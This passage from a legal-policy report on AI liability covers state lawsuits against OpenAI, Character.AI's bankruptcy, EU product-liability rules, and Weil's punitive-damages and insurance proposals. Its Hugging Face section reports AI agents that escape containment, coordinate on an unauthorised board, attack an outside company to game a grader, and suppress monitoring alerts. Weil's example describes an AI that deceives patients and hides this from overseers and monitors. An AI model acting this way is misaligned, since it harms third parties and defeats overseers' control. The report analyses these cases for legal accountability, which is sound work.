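State governments can bring a different kind of case. Florida sued OpenAI in June 2026. On October 14, Arizona, Arkansas, Idaho, Iowa, Kansas, Montana, Nebraska and West Virginia filed eight more suits (Bernard and Hendrix, 2026, *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*). The eight suits share lawyers and much of their wording, but each state sued in its own courts.

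The complaints mainly accuse OpenAI of claiming, particularly to parents, that its products were safe when they were harmful. They cite encouragement of suicide and delusions, dangerous medical advice, and the collection of children's data without proper consent. Iowa makes a separate claim over OpenAI's testing of autonomous agents.

Unlike plaintiffs in a wrongful-death case, the states may not have to prove that ChatGPT caused any particular death. They can support a deception claim by comparing what OpenAI told the public with what it knew. The safety claims they dispute include the app's 12+ and 13+ age ratings and an unfulfilled pledge to devote more computing power to safety research. They also rely on whistleblowers and other insiders who warned about the dangers. A broken pledge is easy to prove from public records, but an internal warning that contradicted an advertisement would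 be stronger evidence that parents were misled about a risk to their children.

State suits could also reveal information that private settlements keep confidential. A state's settlement is normally public, and an attorney general has less reason than a family to accept money in exchange for silence. The states may still settle before trial. Bernard and Hendrix note that many of the claims resemble those against Meta, which settled with state attorneys general in August. Penalties generally go to the state, so families would still need their own suits to get compensation.

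### Character.AI's bankruptcy

Proving a case does plaintiffs little good if the defendant has no money. Character.AI, once valued at more than $1 billion, announced its bankruptcy on October 12, 2026. In early December, a buyer won the auction for its platform with a bid of just over $32 million, subject to court approval.

In an American bankruptcy, lawsuits against the company normally stop, and people with injury claims have to seek payment from what it owns. Lenders with collateral and the costs of the bankruptcy are paid first. The buyer of a platform usually gets it free of old claims. Suppose injured users had valid claims worth $150 million, and lenders and costs took $12 million of the $32 million. The remaining $20 million would cover about 13 cents of each dollar claimed, or less if other creditors shared it. Insurance could add to that.

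Families who had already received their settlement money can probably keep it, because a bankruptcy court can usually reverse ordinary payments to creditors only if the company made them in the 90 days before it filed. Anyone still owed an instalment, or who had not yet sued, is in a much worse position. Slow litigation therefore adds the risk that a family wins its case after the company can no longer pay in full.

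Bankruptcy probably reduced compensation more than deterrence in this case. In Shavell's model, a company's assets limit its incentive to take care, but its decisions depend on the assets it expects to have when claims fall due. When Character.AI designed the app that Sewell used, it could reasonably expect to be worth hundreds of millions of dollars, enough to pay damages for many deaths. It had much less to lose once its business was failing. A start-up that is short of money from the beginning would have a weak incentive to take care throughout.

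A wealthy co-defendant can pay victims when a chatbot's developer can't. Garcia also sued Google, which could easily have paid any likely award, and a bankruptcy doesn't normally stop claims against other defendants. But Google's liability was harder to prove because Garcia had to connect Google to an app that another company ran. An insurance requirement like California's for driverless cars would protect victims of chatbots better than relying on a wealthy co-defendant.

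The sale also affected the evidence. Forty-two state attorneys general objected to a sale of users' chats. Character.AI says the buyer will get adults' data along with the platform, but not the accounts or data of users under 18. Withholding that data protects children's privacy, but those chats may be the only record of what a chatbot told a child. If nobody keeps them, families who have not yet sued could lose their best evidence. A court could protect both the children's privacy and the evidence by ordering a sealed copy that only the affected family and the parties to a lawsuit could open.

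### Europe's new presumptions

The European Union has changed its liability rules to deal with some of these problems. Its new Product Liability Directive (EU 2024/2853) applies to products sold from December 9, 2026, and each member state has to write it into national law. A victim must show a defect, damage and a causal link but doesn't have to show that the maker was careless, as was already the case under the 1985 directive it replaces.

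The directive counts software as a product, whether people install it or use it over the internet, so OpenAI's argument that ChatGPT is a service would do little against a claim under it. Conway's distinction could return in another form, because the directive's introductory text says that information is not a product. A European court may have to decide whether a chatbot's harmful reply is defective software or information. A reply generated for one user is probably better seen as part of how the software works, but no court has settled this.

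Victims can claim for damage including death, physical injury and medically recognised harm to mental health. A diagnosed psychosis could qualify, but ordinary distress would not.

If a victim presents enough facts to make a claim plausible, a court can order the company to disclose relevant evidence. The order must be necessary and proportionate and take account of trade secrets. This power is narrower than American discovery, in which parties can demand large collections of documents, but it is a significant change in countries where victims could obtain little from the other side. A family would still need some initial evidence, which in a chatbot case will usually be the messages on the user's own device.

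The directive leaves the burden of proof on the victim but adds several rebuttable presumptions.

| What has happened | What the court presumes |
|---|---|
| The company fails to disclose evidence as required | The product was defective |
| The product broke a mandatory safety rule meant to prevent this kind of harm | The product was defective |
| The product obviously malfunctioned in foreseeable use | The product was defective |
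| The victim has established a defect, and the harm is of a kind typical of it | The defect caused the harm |
| Proof is excessively difficult despite disclosure, for example because the technology is complex, and a defect or causal link is likely | The product was defective, the defect caused the harm, or both |

Under these rules, if a family in a case like the Raines' proved that the chatbot's handling of self-harm was defective, a court could find that suicide was the kind of harm typical of that defect and presume that the defect caused the death. The company could then use the earlier suicidal thoughts and the medication to rebut the presumption. If the medical evidence was inconclusive, the company would lose, whereas in California the family would. These presumptions will sometimes make a company pay for a death it didn't cause. That is a drawback, but the present rules sometimes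 deny families compensation for deaths a company did cause, and families have less of the evidence.

The benefit of the last presumption depends on how national courts interpret "likely". If they require a probability above 50%, a victim gains little compared with the American standard. The gain could be greater in Germany, where courts require more than a bare probability.

The presumption based on safety rules may be hard to use against general-purpose chatbots, because a victim would have to identify a mandatory rule meant to prevent the harm that occurred. The AI Act's duties on the largest models concern systemic risks, and a company could argue that they are not meant to protect one user from self-harm. More specific rules on how chatbots should treat minors would make this presumption much stronger. Regulation adopted before harm occurs can therefore supply the standard that a court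 applies afterwards.

The old directive still governs products sold before December 9, but a substantial modification can make an existing product count as a new one. Developers often update chatbots, so courts will also have to settle disputes over which updates are substantial enough.

The European Commission proposed a companion AI Liability Directive for fault-based claims in 2022 and withdrew it in 2025, when it saw no prospect of agreement. The directive would have let courts order disclosure of evidence about high-risk systems and, under certain conditions, presume that a defendant's fault had caused an AI system's output. *Unbounded Harms, Bounded Law* treats both directives as recognition that people harmed by AI are at a disadvantage in obtaining evidence. The withdrawal leaves that disadvantage in place for harms outside the product rules. For example, someone rejected by a biased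 hiring system has suffered no injury or property damage, and so still has to rely on national rules of proof.

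## California's suit over the Hugging Face break-in

California is suing OpenAI because OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face in July 2026. The break-in injured nobody, whereas families suing over chatbots have to prove what caused a death or an injury. The state wants penalties for what OpenAI did and a court order to prevent a repeat, so one judge may have to assess both past conduct and future risk.

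### METR's investigation

The most detailed independent account is METR's *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026). Two METR researchers and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI in July and August. They questioned nine OpenAI researchers and examined about 1,300 transcripts, each recording what one agent did and how it reasoned. They also had access to more than 70,000 messages and files that the agents had left for one another.

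OpenAI had meant to keep the agents apart, but about 1,200 of them communicated on a message board they had created, and about 700 joined the attack. When the attack began, 533 agents had been on the board for at least four hours, and more than 90% of them quickly took part.

OpenAI first said that the agents were trying to get the answers to the hacking test they were taking. METR concluded that they were mainly trying to learn how the test was scored. The test's designers estimate that 30–40% of its target programs can't be broken into in the required way, and agents with impossible tasks looked for ways to fake a pass. They believed that a grader would check how they had reached their answers, so hundreds of agents attacked Hugging Face to learn how to get past this check, which OpenAI had never set up. According to METR, they recognised that the attack was unethical and outside their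 task, but joined in because they thought it would help the other agents.

METR could not question the main model, because OpenAI had deactivated it. Three people could not read all the material, so they relied on GPT-5.6 Sol to analyse it. That model made mistakes and had taken part in the attack, and METR could not rule out that it had misled them. METR took no payment, but it used about $400,000 of free access to OpenAI's models. OpenAI could also remove non-public information from the report, though METR says the report marks any cuts that were important to its conclusions.

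The narrow scope that METR accepted is the bigger problem for a court. Its report is good evidence of what the agents did, but California also needs evidence on OpenAI's safeguards and on whether the break-in was part of a wider pattern. METR has said a full investigation, which would also trace the behaviour to its causes in training, could take weeks or months, according to The Decoder's *METR urges independent root cause investigations into AI agent misbehavior*.

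### What California alleges

California Attorney General Rob Bonta announced a formal investigation in August and served a subpoena on OpenAI in late September, according to his office's *Attorney General Bonta Serves Investigative Subpoena on OpenAI* (2026). An attorney general can demand a company's documents before suing, which a family usually cannot do. The office's *Complaint for Abatement, Injunction, Civil Penalties, and Other Equitable Relief*, filed in San Francisco on November 16, accuses OpenAI of supplying little beyond public information, blog posts and redacted messages in response to the subpoena. It also reports that OpenAI admitted losing control of its agents more than 80 times during testing.

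The suit relies on two laws. The first, the Unfair Competition Law (UCL), bans unlawful, unfair or fraudulent business practices. Bonta alleges that OpenAI assured the public that it tested dangerous models under strict control while breaking its own internal policies. The second covers public nuisances, which are unreasonable interferences with something the public shares, such as polluting a river. The alleged nuisance is the danger that OpenAI's testing poses to any computer connected to the internet.

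The alleged harm goes well beyond Hugging Face. The state describes similar attacks on code databases, information websites and foreign government databases that hold health records. It also argues that the public should not have to pay to protect itself from a company's experiments. In Shavell's account, private lawsuits rarely address such thinly spread losses, which is a good reason for a state to sue.

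*California sues OpenAI, seeking court-ordered changes after the Hugging Face hack* (Associated Press, 2026) reports that Bonta wants a judge to make OpenAI change its practices and give up the profits from them. *California sues OpenAI for Hugging Face and other incidents* (Smalley, 2026) reports that he also wants OpenAI to restore money that others lost and pay $2,500 per violation. The size of the penalty depends on what the judge counts as a violation. Eighty losses of control would cost each defendant $200,000, which is trivial for OpenAI. In some earlier deception cases, California courts have counted violations by the number of people who received a misleading statement. A million recipients would bring the maximum to $2.5 billion.

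The state calls the attack "entirely foreseeable". It says OpenAI knew that its models could hack into networks and behaved unpredictably, yet removed their safeguards to test them and put them in a flawed environment without proper oversight. It also says OpenAI "ignored or missed" signs in the preceding weeks that agents had escaped, and learned of the attack only days later, from Hugging Face.

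OpenAI replied that the suit "appears to single out OpenAI" over a problem that every major AI lab has found. It told the Associated Press that it had published technical and independent reports, strengthened its safeguards and created a framework for identifying when agents act against instructions.

### How a company's own words become evidence

Courts generally exclude hearsay, meaning a statement made outside court and offered as proof that it is true. A party's own statements are an exception, so a plaintiff can use a system card against the developer that published it. An internal warning can also show that the company had notice of a danger, even if the warning was partly wrong.

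Harm is usually foreseeable if a reasonable company would have expected that general kind of harm, even if it wouldn't have predicted exactly what happened. One of the investigators behind METR's report called the incident "absolutely wild" in Planned Obsolescence's *The Hugging Face attack surprised me*. An expert's surprise helps OpenAI's defence, but the state only has to show that agents with hacking skills could foreseeably get out and attack somebody, not that anyone expected hundreds of agents to organise themselves. OpenAI also had information that outside experts lacked.

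| Evidence from before the attack | What it helps the state to show | What OpenAI could answer |
|---|---|---|
| Nearly a decade of warnings about AI-powered cyberattacks | OpenAI took this kind of danger seriously | The warnings were general and did not concern this test |
| Tests and system cards that rate models as skilled hackers | The agents were able to attack real systems | An ability to hack is different from a tendency to do it uninstructed |
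| The decision to switch off safeguards | OpenAI knowingly went without a protection it gives the public | Researchers have to remove safeguards to measure a model's full ability |
| Signs of escape in the preceding weeks | Containment was already failing | Nobody understood the signs at the time |

The last row may be the strongest evidence. Agents had been using unauthorised message boards during training since May, and on June 26 a model gained administrator access to an internal OpenAI system for the first time. A court would also want to know who at OpenAI saw these events and when. OpenAI knew of the danger if employees saw the signs and ignored them. Otherwise, the state has to argue that they should have noticed.

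Switching off the safeguards may also have contributed to the attack. METR did not study whether the filters that normally block hacking requests would have prevented it, but thought they would probably have blocked many of the agents' actions. Measuring full ability, the reason OpenAI gave, is a good reason to turn the filters off. But doing so left the test environment as the main protection, which is a reason to make that environment more secure.

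Bonta also cites two later findings. In October, OpenAI reported that agents it used internally had been able to suppress monitoring alerts, and in November it published research showing that more capable models are harder to supervise. These findings can't show what OpenAI knew in July, but they are relevant to whether something similar could happen again.

The three legal theories need different amounts of this evidence. To show deception, Bonta can compare OpenAI's assurances with its practice, whether or not anyone foresaw the attack. Negligence, which an injured company could claim, depends on what OpenAI should have foreseen. Public nuisance may require proof of actual knowledge. In *People v. ConAgra* (2017), a case about lead paint in homes, a California appeals court required proof that the companies knew of the hazard when they promoted the paint, though it let judges infer this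 knowledge from circumstantial evidence. It is unclear whether the same requirement applies to a company's own experiments.

### The incentive not to look

If a company is liable only for dangers it knew about, it has a reason not to look for them. Some of the evidence against OpenAI comes from its own research and admissions, and a rival that investigated less would have given the state less to cite. METR acknowledges a similar problem. Its investigators knew that a harsh report could discourage companies from inviting outsiders in, and they say this influenced some of their drafting and redaction decisions, though they stand by their conclusions.

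Suppose a $1 million test has a 30% chance of finding a weakness that would cost $20 million to fix. If it isn't fixed, the weakness has a 50% chance of causing $100 million of harm. If a company is liable only for weaknesses it knew about, testing and making any necessary repairs costs it $7 million on average, while not testing costs it nothing. If it is also liable for weaknesses a reasonable test would have found, not testing costs it $15 million on average, so testing is cheaper.

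Negligence law already works in the second way, because it covers what a defendant should have known. A company also can't avoid liability by showing that its rivals were equally careless. In *The T.J. Hooper* (1932), a federal appeals court held tugboat owners responsible for barges lost in a storm because their tugs lacked working radios, although few tugs had them. OpenAI's reply that every major lab has this problem would therefore be an incomplete defence to negligence. The reply better supports the claim that the problem is hard to solve.

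Liability for what a company should have known works only if victims can prove what the missing test would have shown. In the example, skipping the test is again cheaper if victims have less than about a 47% chance of proving this ($7 million divided by $15 million). Their chance could easily be that low if the developer has since deactivated the model.

A legal duty to test avoids this difficulty, because failing to test is itself a violation. The EU already requires developers to evaluate models with systemic risk. A company could still comply with a shallow test, so the duty would need minimum standards or independent testers.

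Another option is to limit how plaintiffs can use safety work. American courts generally don't accept repairs made after an accident as proof of earlier negligence, so that defendants are not afraid to make them. This rule would protect OpenAI's new safeguards but usually not the findings that led to them. Aviation law goes further by making the National Transportation Safety Board's (NTSB) conclusions about the cause of a plane crash inadmissible in lawsuits for damages, although the parties can use the underlying facts. The NTSB can also compel evidence. One reader, commenting on the LessWrong copy of *Brief independent investigation of agents’ behavior, reasoning*, wanted AI investigators to have the same level of access, by law if companies would not agree to it. This seems the best solution for serious incidents, since a developer could neither keep the investigators out nor negotiate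 what they examine.

### What a court needs before it orders a company to stop

An injunction is a court order to do something or stop doing it. To get a permanent one, a plaintiff has to prove its case at trial, normally on the "more likely than not" standard, and show that the unlawful conduct is likely to continue or recur. A court can't use an injunction to punish conduct that has ended. California courts also require evidence of a realistic threat, not just fear of future harm.

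A plaintiff who can't wait for trial can ask for a preliminary injunction. A California judge then considers how likely the plaintiff is to win and which side would suffer more in the meantime, and a strong showing on one point can make up for a weaker one on the other. If a government body is enforcing a law that provides for injunctions and will probably win, the court presumes that the harm to the public outweighs the harm to the defendant. The defendant can rebut that presumption by showing that the order would cause it grave or irreparable harm.

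In 1986 the federal judge Richard Posner expressed the balance as a formula. California courts don't have to follow it, but it makes the reasoning clear. A judge should grant the order if

*P* × *H*ₚ > (1 − *P*) × *H*_d

where *P* is the chance that the plaintiff will win at trial, *H*ₚ is the irreparable harm to the plaintiff if the judge refuses the order, and *H*_d is the irreparable harm to the defendant if the judge grants it. In a case about AI risk, *H*ₚ is itself a forecast, because it is the probability of future incidents multiplied by the damage they would do.

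Suppose Bonta asked for better isolation and monitoring of tests, which would cost OpenAI $50 million before trial and prevent an expected $100 million of harm to others. The judge should grant the request if the state has more than a one-in-three chance of winning.

More than 80 losses of control are good evidence that further ones are likely. They are weaker evidence of serious harm, since many may have been minor. The public also doesn't know how many tests OpenAI ran, so it can't work out how often control was lost. OpenAI can also argue that the old rate no longer applies because it has strengthened its safeguards. The judge would then have to decide whether the new safeguards work, as would a licensing authority before approving a test.

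A court is less well equipped than a licensing authority to answer that question. The authority can employ specialists, test the model itself and change its requirements as models improve. A judge relies mostly on experts hired by the two sides, though the court can appoint its own expert or a monitor. But a court allows cross-examination, which could expose weaknesses in a company's safety claims that would stay hidden in a written application.

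Florida has asked for something even closer to licensing. In September, as part of its own suit, it requested a temporary injunction to stop OpenAI from building new models without independent guardrails, according to Stan (2026), in *Stop calling it safe*. If the court agreed, somebody would have to decide which guardrails were good enough, and the judge would in effect be setting up a licensing system for one company. The request was still pending in mid-November. OpenAI said it had paused training its most capable models after Florida's filing and would not resume until it had more safeguards, according to Bot Mutiny's *Nonprofits Sue OpenAI, Anthropic, Google, Meta to Freeze Frontier AI* (2026), which cites Reuters. A voluntary pause weakens the case for an urgent order, but courts are wary of relying on one because the company can end it at any time.

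### The suit to halt frontier development

Four days before California sued, the consumer group Public Citizen and three other nonprofits asked the same San Francisco court for a much broader order. *Advocacy groups sue AI giants to freeze new models* (Swenson, 2026) reports that the nonprofits want to stop Anthropic, Google, Meta, OpenAI and SpaceX from developing or deploying new AI models. Like California, they rely on the UCL. According to Bot Mutiny, the practices they call unlawful include building AI that improves itself, developing superintelligence and deploying systems that can escape their developers' control.

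The nonprofits must first show they are entitled to sue. An attorney general can bring a UCL case on the public's behalf, but a private plaintiff must have lost money or property because of the practice it is challenging. The four groups say they had to divert resources from other work to deal with the threats from the companies' models. In 2023 the California Supreme Court accepted that kind of loss from a doctors' association, provided that the spending was not just preparation for the lawsuit.

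The main evidence of future catastrophe in Irreplaceable Education Fund's *Complaint for Injunctive Relief for Violations of the Unfair Competition Law* (2026) is what the companies and their leaders have said. The complaint quotes Sam Altman's 2015 remark that AI would "probably most likely lead to the end of the world" and cites the estimate by Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, of a roughly 25% chance that things will go "really, really badly". Altman made his remark before OpenAI existed, so it is poor evidence of what the company knew. Amodei's estimate is more recent and more precise, but it is one person's judgment and an admission only against Anthropic.

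The complaint quotes the documents for Anthropic's planned share sale, in which the company told investors in November that a catastrophic AI incident could do more harm than the whole insurance industry could cover. Securities law requires companies to disclose serious risks to investors, so Anthropic could not have stayed silent to avoid helping plaintiffs. The statement concerns how large the harm could be, but the court also needs to know how likely it is.

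The 25% figure covers the whole future of AI, including models from companies that are not defendants. Even if a judge accepted it, the judge would still have to know how far the risk would fall if the five defendants stopped and everyone else continued. If it fell from 25% to 20%, the order would remove a fifth of the risk. If less careful developers took the lead, the risk could rise. None of the quoted warnings includes an estimate of that change.

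Posner's formula gives unstable results for such a case. Suppose the nonprofits have a 5% chance of winning and a freeze until trial would cost the companies $300 billion. The formula would then justify the order only if it prevented more than $5.7 trillion of expected harm. If a catastrophe would do $1,000 trillion of damage, reducing its probability by 0.57 percentage points would be enough. A judge could easily estimate a reduction of that size or none at all, depending on how seriously the judge took the warnings. With harms this large, a tiny probability could justify stopping almost anything, which is a good reason for courts to insist that harm be likely as well as grave. The Supreme Court required this for preliminary injunctions in federal courts in *Winter v. NRDC* (2008), a dispute over the Navy's use of sonar near whales.

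The nonprofits can point to future conduct more easily than California can, because OpenAI can say that its careless testing is over, while all five companies openly intend to build more capable models. Proving that this is unlawful is harder, since no American statute bans the development of frontier models. California judges can also decline to give relief under the UCL when it would draw them into complex economic policy that a legislature or agency is better placed to decide. A judge could well refuse to freeze a whole industry on that ground, whereas an order to secure one company's tests is close to what courts ordinarily do in nuisance cases.

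The companies could also face legal trouble if they agreed among themselves to slow down. Bot Mutiny mentions a separate lawsuit that accuses Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and SpaceX's AI division of illegally agreeing to do so. A court-ordered pause would largely avoid this problem, because the companies would be obeying a judge.

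## Damages for catastrophes that nearly happened

The Hugging Face attack injured nobody, so ordinary damages would cost OpenAI little, even if the attack could have been much worse. Ordinary damages would also fail after a real catastrophe, because the developer could not pay most of the claims, and a large enough disaster might leave no working courts. Weil (2024), in *Tort Law Should Be the Centerpiece of AI Governance*, proposes making developers pay for the risk of catastrophe earlier, in smaller cases that reveal the same danger.

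Courts award punitive damages on top of compensation, usually to punish outrageous conduct. Weil, who teaches law at Touro University, would instead use them to make a company pay for expected harm that it could otherwise ignore.

His main example is an AI system that has to recruit patients for a trial of a risky drug. It can't recruit enough people honestly, so it deceives and coerces others into joining. It hides this from its human supervisors and from a weaker AI system that monitors it. The drug harms 100 people, with losses of $100,000 each. These losses are modest, but the developer could not have been confident that a system willing to do this would limit such behavior to one clinical trial.

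### How the award works

Weil gives the calculation in *How Technical AI Safety Researchers Can Help Implement Punitive Damages*:

*S* = *N* × (*C*ₚ/*C*_T) × (*E*ₚ/*E*_A)

| Term | Meaning | In the drug example |
|---|---|---|
| *S* | Punitive damages for one victim | $20 million |
| *N* | Expected harm from catastrophes too large for anyone to compensate | $2 billion |
| *C*ₚ | The victim's own compensation | $100,000 |
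| *C*_T | Total expected harm of the kind that the company can compensate | $10 million |
| *E*ₚ | Elasticity for this injury: how far precautions against it also reduce the risk of catastrophe | Same as *E*_A |
| *E*_A | The average elasticity for all the injuries that the company can compensate | Same as *E*ₚ |

Weil supposes that deploying the system carried a 0.2% chance of a catastrophe that would do $1 trillion of harm. *N* is therefore $2 billion. Each victim suffered a hundredth of the total injury, so each receives a hundredth of *N*, or $20 million.

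The elasticities matter when a system causes several kinds of injury. If halving the number of injuries of one kind would halve the risk of catastrophe, that kind has an elasticity of 1. If it would cut the risk by only 10%, the elasticity is 0.2. Suppose the same system had also harmed 100 other patients, at $100,000 each, through arithmetic errors in their doses. If deception has an elasticity of 1 and arithmetic errors 0.2, the average is 0.6. Each deceived patient would then receive about $16.7 million, and each patient harmed by an arithmetic error about $3.3 million. The total is still $2 billion, but more of it goes to the cases that resemble the feared catastrophe.

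Because the total depends on *N*, a developer can reduce it by making a catastrophe less likely, but not by preventing half the small injuries and leaving the larger danger alone. The proposal also avoids a hurdle that defeats many victims. They would have to prove only that a risk of a certain size existed, not that a catastrophe was more likely than not.

### Where the 0.2% comes from

If the chance of catastrophe were instead 0.02%, *N* would fall to $200 million and each victim would receive $2 million, even though the patients' injuries and the records of what the system did would be the same. The deception is good evidence that something was wrong with the system, but a jury can't use it to determine whether the chance of a trillion-dollar disaster was 1 in 500 or 1 in 5,000.

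Weil suggests estimating the risk from model evaluations. For each route to catastrophe, one set of tests would estimate the probability that the system could take it, and another the probability that it would if it could. If those probabilities were 5% and 4%, the risk from that route would be 0.2%. But testers are much better at measuring what a model can do than how often it would do something terrible, so they could easily disagree tenfold about the second probability. Lowering it to 0.4% would reduce the risk to 0.02%. Adding up the risks from all the identified routes gives only a lower bound, since the testers may have missed some.

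A licensing authority would need these same estimates before approving the system. Liability for extreme risks therefore still requires forecasts, but the parties would dispute them in court.

Weil accepts that making the estimate is a formidable problem but argues that every policy for reducing AI risk relies on one, at least implicitly. A regulator also has to work out which precautions to require, whereas a court can leave that to the developer. And a jury decides after a particular system has failed in a particular way.

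A rule that Weil himself proposes makes that last advantage smaller than it first appears. The jury should use the estimate that a reasonable person would have made when the developer trained or deployed the system, given what the developer knew or should have known. Experts may use the accident to decide which routes to catastrophe to examine, but they should not raise their probabilities because it happened. The rule is fair to developers, but it excludes much of what a later decision-maker has learned. Evidence about the developer remains useful, such as an internal warning that it ignored or an inexpensive test that would have exposed the deception.

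In AXRP's *Suing Labs for AI Risk with Gabriel Weil*, a 2024 podcast interview, Weil says that rough and noisy jury awards would still give the right incentive if juries were not biased in one direction. This condition is harder to meet than it sounds. Suppose the true risk is 0.02%, but half of juries put it ten times too high and half ten times too low. Their awards would be $2 billion and $20 million, so developers would expect to pay about $1 billion on average, about five times the correct $200 million.

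### Should tort law be the main tool?

Weil was replying to *Tort Law and Frontier AI Governance*, in which van der Merwe, Ramakrishnan and Anderljung (2024) treat lawsuits as a supplement to regulation. They point out that harm is difficult to trace, lawsuits are slow, a company's assets are limited, and judges sometimes limit liability for very large harms because they consider "enormous" liability unfair.

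They also describe a version of the winner's curse, in which the highest bidder at an auction tends to have overestimated what the prize is worth. If developers decide for themselves whether the legal risk is worth taking, those most eager to release may be those who most underestimate the danger, and punitive damages would not restrain a company that is sure it will never pay them.

Weil answers several of these points. A statute could set the rules in advance, so companies would not have to wait for a series of court decisions. Compulsory insurance would give an insurer a financial reason to check an overconfident developer. The punitive damages he proposes are meant to deal with harms larger than a company's assets.

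*Tort Law at the Frontier of Artificial Intelligence* (Ramakrishnan, 2026) uses an example to show how serious that last problem is. A developer with $5 billion of assets faces a possible catastrophe that would do $200 billion of damage, and can choose among three safety programmes. The last two columns follow from Ramakrishnan's figures.

| Safety programme | Cost | Remaining risk | Developer's expected cost under strict liability | Society's expected cost |
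|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | $0 | 2% | $100 million | $4 billion |
| Basic | $10 million | 1% | $60 million | $2.01 billion |
| Advanced | $50 million | 0.5% | $75 million | $1.05 billion |
| Comprehensive | $200 million | 0.1% | $205 million | $400 million |

The comprehensive programme is best for society, but a developer that can lose only $5 billion will choose the basic one. If it expected to pay the whole expected harm through Weil's punitive damages, its costs would match the last column and it would choose the comprehensive programme. This is probably the best argument for his scheme.

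Ramakrishnan prefers negligence because it lets a careful developer escape liability, which gives the developer a reason to take more care even when a catastrophe would bankrupt it. If courts required the advanced programme, the developer would pay $50 million to comply, because taking the basic programme and risking bankruptcy would cost it $60 million. But if courts required the comprehensive programme, complying would cost $200 million, and a developer that cared only about money would still choose the basic one.

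Weil and Ramakrishnan also disagree about whether negligence law applies to the decision to build a dangerous system in the first place. Weil thinks courts ask only whether a company took the usual precautions, just as they ask whether a driver was drunk but not whether the trip was worthwhile. Ramakrishnan replies that courts already hold drug companies negligent for selling a drug that is too harmful for anyone to use. He doubts that a jury would sympathise with a developer who said that nobody could have made the model safe. He seems right about an obviously reckless release, but it is less clear that he is right about a model that carries a 0.2% risk and has large benefits.

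Weil's formula could also strengthen the incentive not to look for dangers, an incentive that worries Ramakrishnan in both articles. A test that raised a developer's own estimate from 0.02% to 0.2% could add $1.8 billion to a later award. Ramakrishnan suggests extra damages for developers that fail to look for harms or to hire independent evaluators, but doubts any such change would be enough. In September 2024 he wrote that regulation might be premature and that tort law was the better way to govern AI. He now says regulation before harm is urgently required, because "highly dangerous capabilities are now emerging".

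### Legal limits on punitive damages

American courts normally award punitive damages only for malice or recklessness, which Weil expects to be hard to prove in most AI cases. But Ramakrishnan thinks a developer would expose itself to punitive damages if it admitted releasing a dangerous model because it had no way to reduce the risk.

The size of the award is a bigger obstacle. In the drug example, each victim's punitive damages are 200 times the compensation. The US Supreme Court said in *State Farm v. Campbell* (2003) that few punitive awards above a single-digit multiple of compensation would satisfy due process. At nine times compensation, the 100 patients would receive a total of $90 million in punitive damages, less than 5% of *N*.

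*Philip Morris v. Williams* (2007) may be even harder to overcome. The court held that a jury can't use punitive damages to punish a company for harming people who are not part of the case. Nearly all the harm in *N* would fall on such people, and none of it has happened.

Weil told AXRP that courts are unlikely to make the change he wants on their own. He is more hopeful about state legislatures, which could drop the requirement of malice or recklessness. A statute would also warn companies in advance, which might ease the Supreme Court's concern about fairness, but it would not obviously overcome the *Williams* rule. A penalty paid to the state might raise fewer of these problems, and it would avoid giving $20 million to somebody who suffered $100,000 of harm.

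### When no small accident comes first

Weil concedes that his scheme "doesn't work well" if small accidents are unlikely to precede large ones. A developer that expects either no trouble or a catastrophe has little reason to fear a lawsuit over a smaller accident. These smaller accidents don't have to happen, because expecting them is enough to change a company's behaviour, but the expectation has to be realistic.

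Some dangers may give no one grounds to sue before the catastrophe happens. A failed attempt to start an epidemic may injure nobody, and a model capable enough to hide its intentions might do no visible harm until it could succeed. Weil replies in the interview that some systems would try too early or have goals too narrow for them to care about getting caught. The many escapes from testing environments in 2026 support him on loss of control, though they also show how awkward the lawsuits could be. The Hugging Face break-in, for example, looks like a near miss, but any punitive award would have to be based on the company's own losses.

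Awards also have to be large enough to make up for the cases where the failure doesn't happen and the developer pays nothing. Suppose the failure in the drug trial had only a 10% chance of happening. If a jury would award $2 billion after a failure, the developer's expected liability at release is only $200 million, a tenth of the harm it risked. Weil's formula corrects for this if the jury follows his definition of *C*_T as *expected* harm. Ten per cent of $10 million is $1 million, so each patient would receive $200 million, for a total of $20 billion. But he also suggests that juries could estimate *C*_T from the harm the system actually did, which removes the correction. Keeping the correction produces awards that could bankrupt the developer, and the company's limited assets again weaken the incentive.

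Weil says such damages could also fail if the cheapest ways to prevent small injuries do nothing about the large risk. For example, a developer might train a model not to deceive patients without changing whatever made it deceptive. Weil sees no strong reason to expect this or a shortage of near misses, but says that either might call for other policies.

### Pricing the risk through insurance

Weil would require developers to carry more liability insurance as their models gain dangerous capabilities. In one version, a regulator would decide how much harm a system could do, and the developer could deploy it only after finding an insurer willing to cover that amount. The developer would start paying for the risk on the day of release, before any accident. Victims could also collect from the insurer if the developer filed for bankruptcy, as Character.AI did in October 2026.

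Weil calls this "a bit of a hybrid" of liability and regulation. In practice the insurer would do much of a licensing authority's work, and the developer would have to persuade it to provide coverage. An insurer that could not judge the risk might refuse.

To set a price, an insurer needs to know how often losses will occur, how large they will be and whether many customers could suffer them at once. Insurers have no past claims from AI catastrophes to learn from. If estimates of the yearly risk run from 0.02% to 2%, the expected yearly loss on a $10 billion policy ranges from $2 million to $200 million. Trout (2024) notes in *Liability and Insurance for Catastrophic Losses* that insurers charge extra for such uncertainty.

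Weil said in 2024 that existing insurance policies tended to stop at about $10 billion. Using his figure of a 0.2% chance of a $1 trillion catastrophe, an insurer with that limit would expect to lose $20 million, while the expected harm to society is $2 billion. A premium based on the insurer's own losses would therefore reflect only 1% of the expected harm. Weil would use punitive damages for the harm above the limit.

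Nuclear power is the usual precedent. Under the Price-Anderson Act of 1957, American reactor operators must each carry $500 million of insurance, and the amount they have to pay after an accident is capped. If an accident costs more than the insurance covers, all operators contribute to a shared fund. Together, the insurance and the fund provide about $16 billion. Liability is strict and falls on the operator alone, so victims don't have to work out which supplier was at fault.

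Nuclear insurers also had too few accidents to set prices from past claims. According to Trout, they model how an accident could develop and send specialist engineers to inspect the plants. A mutual insurer owned by the utilities requires its members to join the Institute of Nuclear Power Operations, an industry body that does its own inspections. The institute once helped force out a utility's chief executive by showing the company's board and the federal regulator that managers had ignored warnings. Trout wants similar rules for frontier developers, with a cap on liability far above what they could pay themselves. He thinks a cap much higher than about $200 billion would make AI companies build less without making them more careful.

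Weil rejects the comparison with nuclear power. He argues that engineers know how to make a reactor safe but nobody knows how to do this for an arbitrarily capable AI system, so developers should bear the risk of the worst outcomes, without a liability cap that leaves the public to bear the rest. His objection also weakens the case for insurance, because an insurer's inspector needs to know what a safe system looks like. Nuclear power also offers no evidence that insurance can replace licensing, because reactor operators need both.

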